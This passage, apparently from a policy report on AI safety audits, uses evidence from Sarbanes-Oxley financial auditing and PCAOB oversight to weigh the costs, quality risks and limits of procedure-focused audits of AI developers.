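The percentages also leave out what a company gains from an audit. Studies that GAO reviewed suggest that investors demand better terms from companies with less reliable disclosures. A developer that borrowed $10 billion would recover the full $3.2 million cost if an AAL-2 audit lowered its interest rate by about 0.032 percentage points (our calculation). Nobody has shown that lenders would offer such a discount for an AI audit.

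### What a cheap audit buys

We found no study that isolates the effect of low fees on audit quality. At our day rate, though, a fee of $100,000 pays for 42 days of work, compared with 150 in our AAL-1 estimate. An auditor who wins a contract at that price has to skip tests, use less experienced staff or lose money. Customers may not notice a careless audit, because it can end in the same clean report as a careful one.

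Restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published, give some indirect evidence of whether the auditor's check reduces errors. Companies exempt from the check make up about half of all companies that file accounts, and they issued 62 percent of restatements in 2023. But exempt companies also tend to be smaller and younger, with less developed controls. Paying for the check made no visible difference between 2014 and 2016, when the rate of serious restatements was 2.5 percent a year at exempt companies that were not newly listed growth firms and 2.7 percent at medium-sized companies that had to have the check.

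Expensive audits also miss many serious problems. In one study that GAO cites, auditors had warned of serious weaknesses in internal controls at only 34 percent of companies that later had to correct their accounts. At the rest, they had approved the controls and changed their opinion after the problem became public. In another study, auditors had reported serious weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds came to light.

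Good procedures do not guarantee accurate results. Cunningham (2025), in testimony to Congress, criticized Sarbanes-Oxley for treating procedures and results as equally important. A company can have strong controls and still publish false accounts. An AI developer could likewise follow every step of its safety policy and release a dangerous model, so an audit limited to procedures might be poor value even at a low price.

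The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms, sets their auditing standards and can punish poor work. An audit committee member whose company's audit fee more than tripled blamed the PCAOB's growing demands for much of the increase. PCAOB officials replied that neither the relevant standard nor their approach to inspections had changed.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If the nonprofit repeated a tenth of the auditor's work on each AAL-2 audit, the check would take 50 days and cost $120,000, about 4 percent of the total (our calculation). These checks would also make it riskier for an auditor to offer a price too low to cover the necessary work.
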